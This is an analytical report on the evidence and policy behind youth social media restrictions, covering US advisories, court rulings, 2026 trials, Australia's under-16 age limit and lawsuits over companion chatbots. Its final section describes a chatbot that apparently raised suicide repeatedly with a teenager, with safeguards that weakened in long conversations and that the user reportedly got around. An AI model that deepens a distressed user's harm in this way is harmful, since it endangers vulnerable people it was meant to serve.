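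There is even less evidence on chatbots. The advisory lists them as an emerging concern, but only one sentence attributes new risks to companion AI, and its only citation is a three-page article in the medical journal *JAMA*. The advisory then calls on policymakers to investigate, which is proportionate to the evidence, but readers who see chatbots listed beside social media might assume that researchers have studied both equally.

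The advisory goes further in its other recommendations, suggesting no screens before 18 months of age, less than an hour a day under six, and two hours a day from six to 18, although teenagers already average four hours or more. It also asks schools to ban phones for the whole school day, and technology companies to display a warning before each use and to remove autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms.

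The advisories are not binding. The Washington Examiner's *Surgeon general advisory raises concern about screen time for children and teenagers* (2026) compares an advisory to a public service announcement. An advisory's influence therefore depends on whether people trust the surgeon general's office. The Star's *A vacant surgeon general's office issues a warning about screen time* (2026) reports that the office had been without a Senate-confirmed holder since January 2025 when the second advisory appeared, and that staff members and one of Kennedy's close advisers wrote the document. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, thought it sounded "a little too certain". Unlike the 1964 report on smoking, neither advisory came from a committee that the industry had vetted.

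### From advisories to warning labels

In June 2024 Murthy called for a warning label on social media, modelled on the one for cigarettes. A Surgeon General cannot impose a label, so he was asking Congress to require one. According to the Washington Examiner, conservative Republicans attacked the proposal at the time as government overreach. Two years later a Republican administration asked companies to show a warning voluntarily.

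State legislatures acted before Congress did. Minnesota passed the first warning-label law in 2025, to apply from July 2026, and California and New York followed later that year. California's law, which applies from 2027, requires platforms to show minors a warning when they first open the app each day and again after three hours of use. The second warning must last at least 30 seconds and cannot be skipped. The required text attributes the warning to the Surgeon General and tells users that social media "has not been proven safe for young users," which reflects the lack of proof described in Murthy's advisory.

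A mistaken label would do little harm, but any label forces a company to speak, which the First Amendment also limits. Since Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), courts have applied a lenient test when a government requires businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A warning that smoking causes cancer easily passes this test. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked health warnings that Texas had ordered for pornographic websites, because their claims were too contested for the lenient test. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring platforms to show minors notices about social media's effects on health and the developing brain.

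California's wording may be easier to defend, since the Surgeon General did issue such a warning. A company could still object that the state is making it present one side of a scientific dispute.

### What researchers disagree about

In a federal household survey, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8 per cent in 2009 to about 20 per cent in 2021. Smartphones and social media spread over the same period. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise, if any, social media caused.

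The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known sceptical analysis in 2019, using three large surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Results from such data can vary widely depending on which questions researchers use to measure well-being and which other factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis and compared the results. Teenagers who used more digital technology tended to have slightly lower well-being, but differences in use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Eating potatoes regularly had almost as negative an association with well-being.

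Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Jean Twenge, who studies generational change, objected that the analysis lumped social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which would account for 2 to 4 per cent of the differences. This is a fair criticism of how people have used the potato comparison, but a larger correlation still does not show which came first. The doubled risk in the study Murthy cited does not show causation either, because it is small enough that a hidden trait such as loneliness could explain it.

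Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, told the *New York Times*, in the article The Star republished, that much of the existing research does not suggest that social media is a major predictor of mental health problems. She said that children who are already struggling are more likely to spend time online, and she thinks this explains much of the association between social media use and poor mental health.

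Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used Facebook's gradual rollout to colleges between 2004 and 2006 to separate cause from effect. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same months at colleges still waiting for it. Students did not choose when their college got access, so loneliness among individual students cannot easily explain the result. The method assumes that mental health at both sets of colleges would otherwise have moved in parallel.

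The study's data contained 359,827 observations. The 2023 advisory reports that Facebook's arrival was associated with a 9 per cent increase in depression over the baseline and a 12 per cent increase in anxiety. On a combined index, mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 47th percentile. This is probably the best evidence that a social network has harmed the mental health of a whole population of young people. But the students were adults, and Facebook in 2005 had no smartphone app, no "like" button and no algorithmic feed. Murthy argued that younger users might be more vulnerable, which is plausible, but the study did not measure this.

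Experiments give a more direct test. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned American adults either to be paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections or to keep their accounts. Those who deactivated reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who did not. The advisory describes this effect as 25 to 40 per cent of that of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy, which makes it sound larger. Both descriptions can be accurate because those interventions have modest average effects themselves.

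Allcott and a large team of academics and Meta researchers ran a much bigger experiment before the 2020 presidential election and published the results in 2025. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Those who deactivated their accounts for six weeks reported an improvement in happiness, depression and anxiety of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, compared with people who deactivated for only the first week. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, which fits Haidt's emphasis on girls.

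These experiments could overstate or understate the harm. Participants knew that they had quit, and those who believed social media was bad for them may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Haidt argues that experiments on individuals miss the main harm. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he writes that childhood as a whole has changed, and that teenagers see less of each other in person, sleep less and concentrate less because everyone has moved online. A girl who quits for a month while all her friends stay on the app may be left out. The college study avoids this problem because whole campuses joined at about the same time, but its estimate is not much larger than the experimental ones.

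A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reviewed the research in December 2023, seven months after Murthy's advisory. It found that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The committee still recommended action, including industry design standards, better handling of online harassment and researcher access to company data. It preferred these to broad bans because social media also helps some teenagers.

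Haidt wants no social media before 16, the age Australia has since chosen for its national limit. He argues that waiting for certainty would expose another generation to the risk, while delaying access does children little harm. Odgers replies that a government that blames phones may neglect poverty, violence and poor mental health care, and that an isolated gay teenager may lose the only supportive community available. They disagree about the data and about what a teenager loses if a restriction turns out to be mistaken.

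### How a small average can hide serious harm

A small average effect on mental health can still mean many more cases of depression, though both sides sometimes treat the average as if it settled how many teenagers social media harms. Suppose there are 20 million teenagers, the most distressed 10 per cent count as depressed, and social media worsens everyone's mental health by 0.05 standard deviations. Hardly any teenager would notice so small a change. But if distress follows a bell curve, the depressed share would rise from 10 to about 10.9 per cent, which is about 180,000 more cases.

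The average effect would also be 0.05 standard deviations if 19 million teenagers were unaffected and the other million got worse by a full standard deviation, which is enough to make an average teenager more distressed than five in six of their peers. If another million improved by the same amount, the average would be zero, and a study that reported only averages would find no effect.

Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) found signs that social media affects teenagers differently when they questioned 63 Dutch teenagers by smartphone six times a day for a week. After scrolling through other people's posts, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 10 per cent tended to feel worse and 44 per cent felt no different. The study was small and measured passing moods, not illness, but it suggests that an average effect describes few individual teenagers well.

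What a regulator should do depends on how the harm is distributed. If social media harms all teenagers slightly, measures that reduce everyone's use a little would be justified. If it harms a few severely, regulators should find out who they are and which features hurt them, since a general age limit would take something useful or harmless from most of the teenagers it covered. Lawsuits bring severe cases to light but cannot show how many there are.

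### What courts require of laws that restrict speech

Murthy wanted companies to bear the burden of scientific doubt, but the Supreme Court places that burden on the government when a law restricts speech because of its content. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Court voted seven to two to strike down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The majority applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. California had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

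California relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that these studies showed correlation, not causation, and that the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. Anderson had found effects of about the same size from television, and had said that children who watch Bugs Bunny cartoons show them too. The state argued that legislators may choose between competing studies. Scalia answered that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice." Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought that judges lack the expertise to overrule a legislature on a technical dispute when many researchers and paediatric associations support its view.

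Much of the evidence on social media would probably fail the test in Brown. It is better than the video game research because it includes a natural experiment and large randomised trials, but those studies looked at adults and found small effects. A state's chance of winning therefore depends heavily on whether the judge applies strict scrutiny.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged many of the state laws. In March 2025 a federal judge struck down an Arkansas law that required age checks and parental consent for minors' accounts. The judge treated the law as a content-based restriction on speech and found it poorly targeted at the harms the state had described. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while the lawsuit continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that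 NetChoice had not shown it needed emergency relief.

States have done better in court when they regulate platform features. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of a California law that limits personalised feeds for minors, though it blocked a rule on displaying "like" counts. Two months later another appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14, which applies to platforms with features such as infinite scroll. The Florida judges considered the law content-neutral and used intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court has not settled how far this approach can go. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), it said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts under its own standards, but it left open whether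 the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

The Supreme Court gave the states some further help in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025). Texas had required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, without requiring Texas to prove that pornography injures teenagers. The majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, so the law burdened only adults, and only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material.

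The ruling shows that an age check is not unconstitutional in itself, but it does not let states treat Instagram like a pornographic website, because teenagers have a right to read and publish most of what appears there. As in the Ethyl and Benzene cases, the legal category determines how much evidence the government needs.

### The trials of 2026

A lawsuit for damages raises a narrower question than a general law does, because the jury only has to decide whether a company's carelessness contributed to one person's injury, not what social media does to teenagers on average. In California, the plaintiff must show that the carelessness was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the injury, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause.

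The first such case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM, who said that a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app.

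This verdict is consistent with the National Academies' finding, which concerned the whole population. Social media could seriously harm one woman and still have little effect on the national average. But the jury had to use her history and testimony from experts who disagreed to infer how her life would have gone without Instagram and YouTube, so the verdict is weak evidence about other teenagers.

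Her lawyers also had to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. They did so by targeting design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than users' posts. Meta argued after the trial that this distinction fails because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, since infinite scroll holds people's attention only if the feed contains something they want to see. The plaintiff can answer that she would have watched the same videos for less time without autoplay.

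The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. Such notices contain no arguments, which the lawyers submit later. If the higher courts accept Meta's reading of Section 230, thousands of similar lawsuits could fail regardless of the evidence of harm.

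Settlements ended a second trial in Los Angeles before it properly began. Meta settled during jury selection, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then settled with two plaintiffs on 2 November. A settlement compensates the plaintiffs without any finding about cause.

Internal documents have been important to these disputes since 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published material copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. According to one slide, 32 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. This is a percentage of the girls who already felt bad, although people often quote it as if it applied to all girls, and it is based on what the girls believed about the cause.

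A court filing by school districts, made public in November 2025, described a more informative study that Meta had worked on with the research company Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. According to the filing, one employee worried that keeping the results secret would make the company look like the tobacco industry. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed and participants' existing beliefs about Facebook had influenced their answers. That objection is reasonable and also applies to the published deactivation experiments, but outsiders could not assess it for five years because Meta had not published the study.

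Documents like these can prove what a company knew and whether its public statements were honest, so they are most useful in deception cases, which do not depend on measuring the harm to teenagers. State attorneys general have relied on deception claims. New Mexico's investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms, and a jury there found against the company a day before the Los Angeles verdict and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta has said it will appeal.

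A larger case began in Oakland, California, in August. Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids*, reports that four states alleged Meta had designed its platforms to hook children and had hidden the mental health risks. About a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. That is about one month of the company's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

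The product changes in the proposed settlement may matter more than the money. Meta would put a hard cap on children's daily use of Facebook and Instagram, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and limit features such as "like" counts. An appeals court had blocked California's rule on "like" counts a year earlier. Because Meta agreed to the changes, the states did not have to show that the features cause depression or that a law requiring the changes would survive a First Amendment challenge. The agreement binds only Meta, so a teenager who reaches the daily cap on Instagram can switch to TikTok.

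## Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts

Australia was the first country to adopt the age limit that Haidt recommends. Since 10 December 2025, the major social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. This is a precautionary rule, meaning a binding restriction that a government adopts before anyone has established the harm. Unusually, the government also arranged to measure the rule's effects. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed more than 4,000 families just before the limit began and plans to keep surveying them until late 2027.

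### Eight days in Parliament

In late 2024 Parliament had much the same evidence as Murthy. The Educator's report on the Senate vote cited the same doubled risk among heavy users as the 2023 advisory. Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, told Parliament that almost two-thirds of Australians aged 14 to 17 had seen extremely harmful content online, such as drug abuse or self-harm material. Her figure measures exposure, not injury, and neither figure is a reason to set the limit at 16 rather than 14.

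Some of the numbers that people now quote in support of the law came out after it passed. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal *eClinicalMedicine*, cites a government-commissioned study as the background to the ban. In that study, 96 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, and about 70 per cent of them had seen harmful content. eSafety published those results in 2025.

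More than 140 academics and child-welfare organisations signed an open letter against a ban in October 2024. They called it too blunt an instrument and argued that it would give companies less reason to make their platforms safe for the children who stayed on them. They also doubted that age checks would work, and wanted safety standards for platforms instead of a ban. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, compared the limit to the drinking age, which some teenagers evade but which still sets a norm for parents and children. If the purpose is to set a norm, a law can do some good even when many children get around it, but only if it changes what they think their friends are doing.

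The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024. According to Cliffipedia's *Online Safety Amendment*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, a Senate committee gave the public 24 hours to comment and asked for submissions of no more than two pages. It received 15,000 and reported on 26 November, too soon to have weighed them all. The House of Representatives passed the bill the next day, the Senate then passed it by 34 votes to 19, and Parliament finished with it on 29 November.

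Parliament managed this partly by postponing difficult decisions. The bill did not specify which age-checking technology platforms should use, according to Fraser and Griffiths's parliamentary library briefing for members, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*. It left eSafety to write guidelines on reasonable steps, and companies had a year to prepare. The government must also begin a formal review of the law before December 2027.

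### What platforms have to do

The law restricts only accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. Neither children nor parents face any penalty. eSafety considers the law to cover Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It has told these platforms that asking users for their age is not enough by itself. They can also estimate age from a photograph or a user's behaviour, or check an identity document.

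A child having an account does not prove that a platform broke the law. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), its March compliance update, explains that a court would consider all the steps a company took, what was technically feasible and how the service works. eSafety therefore needs evidence from inside each company to win a penalty, even if many children say in surveys that they still have accounts.

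### How the evaluation works

The evaluation follows 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. eSafety collected baseline data in November and December 2025 and planned further surveys after three, six, 12 and 24 months. eSafety will also interview families, track phone use among volunteers and link the answers to education and health records. Its *Social media age restrictions evaluation* names Stanford University's Social Media Lab as lead academic partner and an advisory group of 11 experts, including Amy Orben, who co-wrote the sceptical analysis with the potato comparison.

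eSafety is evaluating a law that it also enforces, so it has an interest in the answer. To guard against this, it registered its outcomes and methods publicly in advance, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient measure later. The outside academics also review its reports.

A more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The limit took effect for every Australian under 16 on the same day, whereas Braghieri and colleagues could compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not have it yet. The surveys also took place at different points in the Australian school year, with the baseline at the end of the year and the first follow-up in March and April, during term. Children reported doing more homework at the follow-up, and eSafety suspects the time of year explains the increase. The 12-month survey, planned for November and December 2026, will avoid this difference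 in timing because it falls at the same time of year as the baseline.

### The first three months

The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), come from 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both surveys. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Daily social media use went from 61 to 58 per cent, which eSafety treats as little change.

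Of every 100 children, 37 had an account both before and after the minimum age took effect, and five had acquired one. Thirteen had lost all their accounts, but ten of them still used restricted platforms without one, and only three had stopped. On TikTok, the share of children with an account fell from 28.2 to 21.7 per cent, while the share using the platform barely changed, from 35.8 to 34.6 per cent.

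Children who still had accounts could give more than one reason:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of account holders |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get around the check | 10.9% |
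| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

eSafety blames the platforms, and Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, in *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, also stresses that half the remaining account holders had never faced a check. The table mostly supports them. But more than a third of these children had an account with a false age on it, and a platform that wants to catch them has to check or estimate the ages of people who say they are adults, which adults may resent.

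An independent study by the University of Newcastle found more evasion. It surveyed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 before the limit and three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, about two-thirds had encountered some kind of age check, and 15 to 19 per cent had used a fake account. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The older group is the closest available comparison. If use would otherwise have risen among 14- and 15-year-olds too, the limit had a somewhat larger effect than their small decline suggests, though 408 people is a small sample to divide by age.

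Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. Children may be hiding their use, or parents may assume that the law has ended it. eSafety also suggests that publicity before the law took effect made parents unusually attentive at the baseline. Under any of these explanations, parents are now less likely to know where to look if their child runs into trouble online.

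### Why the figures disagree

Two earlier figures made the limit look far more effective. The first, in eSafety's January 2026 announcement *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, counted the accounts companies had restricted in the first half of December. The second came from a survey of 898 parents, summarised in eSafety's March update, and showed a much steeper fall in account holding than the children later reported.

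| Source of the figure | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Accounts removed or restricted | Not applicable | 4.7 million |
| Parents, January to February 2026 | Children aged 8 to 15 with an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Children, March to April 2026 | Children aged 10 to 15 with an account they had recently used | 52.4% | 42.1% |

The 4.7 million are accounts, not children. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner commenced evaluation of Social Media Minimum Age* gives a preliminary estimate of 1.194 million young people affected, which would make about four accounts each. Many children had accounts on several platforms, and some of those accounts were dormant. Where one login opens several services, a company may also have had to block a child from a platform the child had never visited. eSafety warned against using the number to judge compliance.

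The parents' survey does count children, but it was carried out after the limit began, so its "before" figure depends on parents' memory. It also included eight- and nine-year-olds, and took place two months earlier, when fewer children had had time to open new accounts. The most important problem is that parents can report only the accounts they know about. Suppose half of all children have accounts throughout, and parents know about 77 per cent of those accounts before the limit and 67 per cent afterwards, matching the change in their awareness of use. A survey of parents would then show the share of children with accounts falling from about 38 to 33 per cent, even though it had not changed.

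The children's answers are better evidence because the same children answered before and after, though a child may not want to admit to an account in a government survey. Meta may also have lowered the number of accounts reported in the baseline survey. AAP's *Aussie social media ban complaints lost in digital void* reports that the company began deactivating 500,000 accounts less than a week before the law took effect, and some families may have answered the baseline survey after that.

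The parents' figure was nevertheless the one reported abroad. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* based its headline on the fall from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent, for readers in Malaysia, which was preparing its own age limit. The children's figures show a fall of 20 per cent, and the share using the platforms fell by only 5 per cent.

### What the results say about harm

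Sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing did not change in the first three months. Because most children kept using the platforms, this does not show that social media was harmless or that fears of isolation were unfounded. In the Meta experiment, people who quit Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations. If use fell by 4.4 percentage points and each child who stopped gained that much, the average across all children would improve by less than 0.003 standard deviations, which is too little for a survey of 803 children to detect.

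Complaints are no more informative. eSafety saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse in January and February 2026 compared with a year earlier. Howell (2026) cites this in *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?* as part of her argument that the limit is neither effective nor proportionate, but she also notes that eSafety handled only about 840 complaints of cyberbullying against children in a year. Publicity about the law may also have encouraged reporting, as it did with benoxaprofen.

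The law's early bad effects on children also look small. Before it took effect, 43.8 per cent of children expected it to affect them badly. Three months in, 19.9 per cent said it had, 11.5 per cent reported a good effect, and 65.4 per cent reported no effect. These numbers could change if platforms start removing most underage accounts.

Children's beliefs about their peers' social media use have changed more than their behaviour. The share who thought most people their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, and fewer thought those without it are missing out. This is the change Haidt and Albanese hoped for. But most of their peers were still on the platforms, and the change in beliefs may not last once children notice this.

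### Larger fines and slow enforcement

The government responded to the weak results by strengthening the law. In June 2026, before eSafety had published the evaluation's first report, the government proposed doubling the maximum fine from 30,000 to 60,000 penalty units, the unit in which Australian law sets fines. By October, 60,000 units were worth A$109.2 million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026). eSafety can also now demand documents from platforms and question their current and former employees. In *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban*, the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, called these powers a licence for fishing expeditions. The powers are intrusive, but without a company's internal records, eSafety would struggle to prove what steps the company could reasonably have taken.

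eSafety had hoped to decide on enforcement against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube by the middle of 2026. In eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, explained the lack of fines by saying "we do not have a fine-issuing button". On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, expected court action against all five, but that eSafety had not yet filed a case. Meta said it had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts and argued that phone operating systems or app stores should check ages once for every app.

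### AI companions

The age limit does not cover companion chatbots. It applies to services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with each other, and a person talking to a chatbot is not interacting with another user. Australia regulates chatbots through separate industry codes, which since March 2026 have required services to keep sexual material, and content that promotes self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, away from users under 18. A 14-year-old may therefore have a chatbot account but not an Instagram account, although researchers know much less about the effects of chatbots than about those of social media.

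Anecdotes helped put chatbots on eSafety's agenda. Inman Grant has described reports from school nurses about 10- and 11-year-olds who spent hours a day with AI companions. In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children. The evaluation has so far found no significant change in how often children use AI chatbots and companions, so there is no sign that the age limit has pushed children towards them. In September 2026 the government published a draft bill for a broader duty of care, which MLex (2026) says would make platforms deal with online harms proactively.

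### Countries that are following Australia

Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws, according to Xinhua. Inman Grant, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, also names Malaysia and Ireland. Indonesia's communications minister said in December 2025 that her country would introduce restrictions in 2026. The Straits Times, in *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026), noted that many nations wanted to copy the ban while evidence mounted that it had done little.

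A government that believes the harm is serious has a reason not to wait, since eSafety will not collect its 24-month data until the end of 2027. It can still learn from Australia's first three months that an age limit without effective age checks leaves most children's access to social media unchanged. Countries that start at different times could also give researchers the comparison group that Australia lacks, if each surveys its children before its limit begins.

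## Companion chatbots: deaths, lawsuits and the first state laws

When American legislators began writing laws for companion chatbots in 2025, most of what they knew about the danger came from a few bereaved families. Megan Garcia filed the first widely reported lawsuit in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at 14 after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented personalities. Garcia argued that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it and lacked adequate safeguards for a child who wrote about suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

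Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined to decide, at that early stage, whether a chatbot's output is speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025. Their son Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, later told it about his suicidal thoughts, and died that April at 16. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one intervened. OpenAI answered that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use by getting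 around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. The case is still pending.

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, alongside a Texas mother who spoke anonymously about her son's self-harm. Six weeks later, Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots.

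More families sued after that. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, counts five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in November 2025. By June 2026 there were at least 20 against all AI companies. California's courts have combined many of the cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, which included 33 lawsuits by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of those plaintiffs are users suing over their own delusions or breakdowns. Publicity and easier access to lawyers may explain part of the growth. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), one advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, had helped file a dozen of the complaints before it added four more in October.

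### What the transcripts add

A chat log has a date on every message, whereas a doctor who reports a suspected drug reaction often depends on the patient's memory of what happened and when. Anyone who reads the whole log can check whether the user's suicidal thoughts came before the heavy use, whether the chatbot suggested a helpline, and whether its replies got worse as the conversation went on.

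The logs can also match a failure the company has admitted in general terms. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters had missed content they should have blocked. That admission makes a complaint describing months of worsening replies more believable.

The public sees only the chat logs that plaintiffs' lawyers choose to excerpt. OpenAI objected that the Raines' excerpts lacked context, then gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Even full transcripts from the lawsuits would not show whether people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide are very rare or far outnumber the dead, because those people have no reason to sue.

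Transcripts also go out of date. The suits filed in 2025 mostly concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so a regulator who reads a transcript from 2024 is reading about a product no longer sold in that form. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. But OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test, and the clinicians who rated its models' replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

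### How many users would die by suicide anyway

The same OpenAI document contains the best available figure on how many people talk to a chatbot about suicide. The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which implied 1.2 million people a week. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts weekly users at about 1.2 billion in December 2026. If the share has stayed the same, 1.8 million people a week now have such conversations.

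This is a count of distressed people who use ChatGPT, and it would be large even if ChatGPT helped every one of them. It is also uncertain, because OpenAI says its software has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless user in 2,000, it would produce 600,000 false positives a week, a third of the total.

A weekly figure also can't show whether ChatGPT's users are unusually suicidal. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if the same people have these conversations every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8 per cent, if different people have them each week. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, which falls within that range. OpenAI could easily narrow the range by publishing a yearly count.

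To see how many deaths to expect, start with the worldwide suicide rate, which UN News (2025) gives as 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021. Applied to ChatGPT's weekly users, it gives:

1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 106,800 deaths a year

That is about 2,050 deaths a week, assuming ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. The real number could be quite different, because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. The lowest regional rate that UN News reports, 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean, would give 48,000 deaths a year. The American rate of 14.4, from the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), would give about 173,000. Since the calculation covers people who use ChatGPT every week, most of those who die will have opened it within days of their death, and some will have told it how they felt.

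Most of the lawsuits are American, so American numbers are a fairer comparison. The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024, and about half of its adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey that JCOTS cites. If people who die by suicide are as likely to use chatbots as adults in general, roughly 24,000 chatbot users die by suicide each year. The 20 wrongful-death cases, a few of which concern killings rather than suicides, amount to fewer than one for every thousand of those deaths.

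Coincidence alone could therefore produce far more than 20 such cases, but chatbots could still be causing real harm. If they raised their users' risk of suicide by 1 per cent, about 240 more people would die each year in the United States, many times the number of lawsuits. National statistics would not reveal the increase, since annual suicides fell by about 650 between 2022, when they peaked at 49,476 according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, and 2024. If chatbots instead lowered the risk by 1 per cent, they would save about 240 lives a year, and families would still have filed the same lawsuits.

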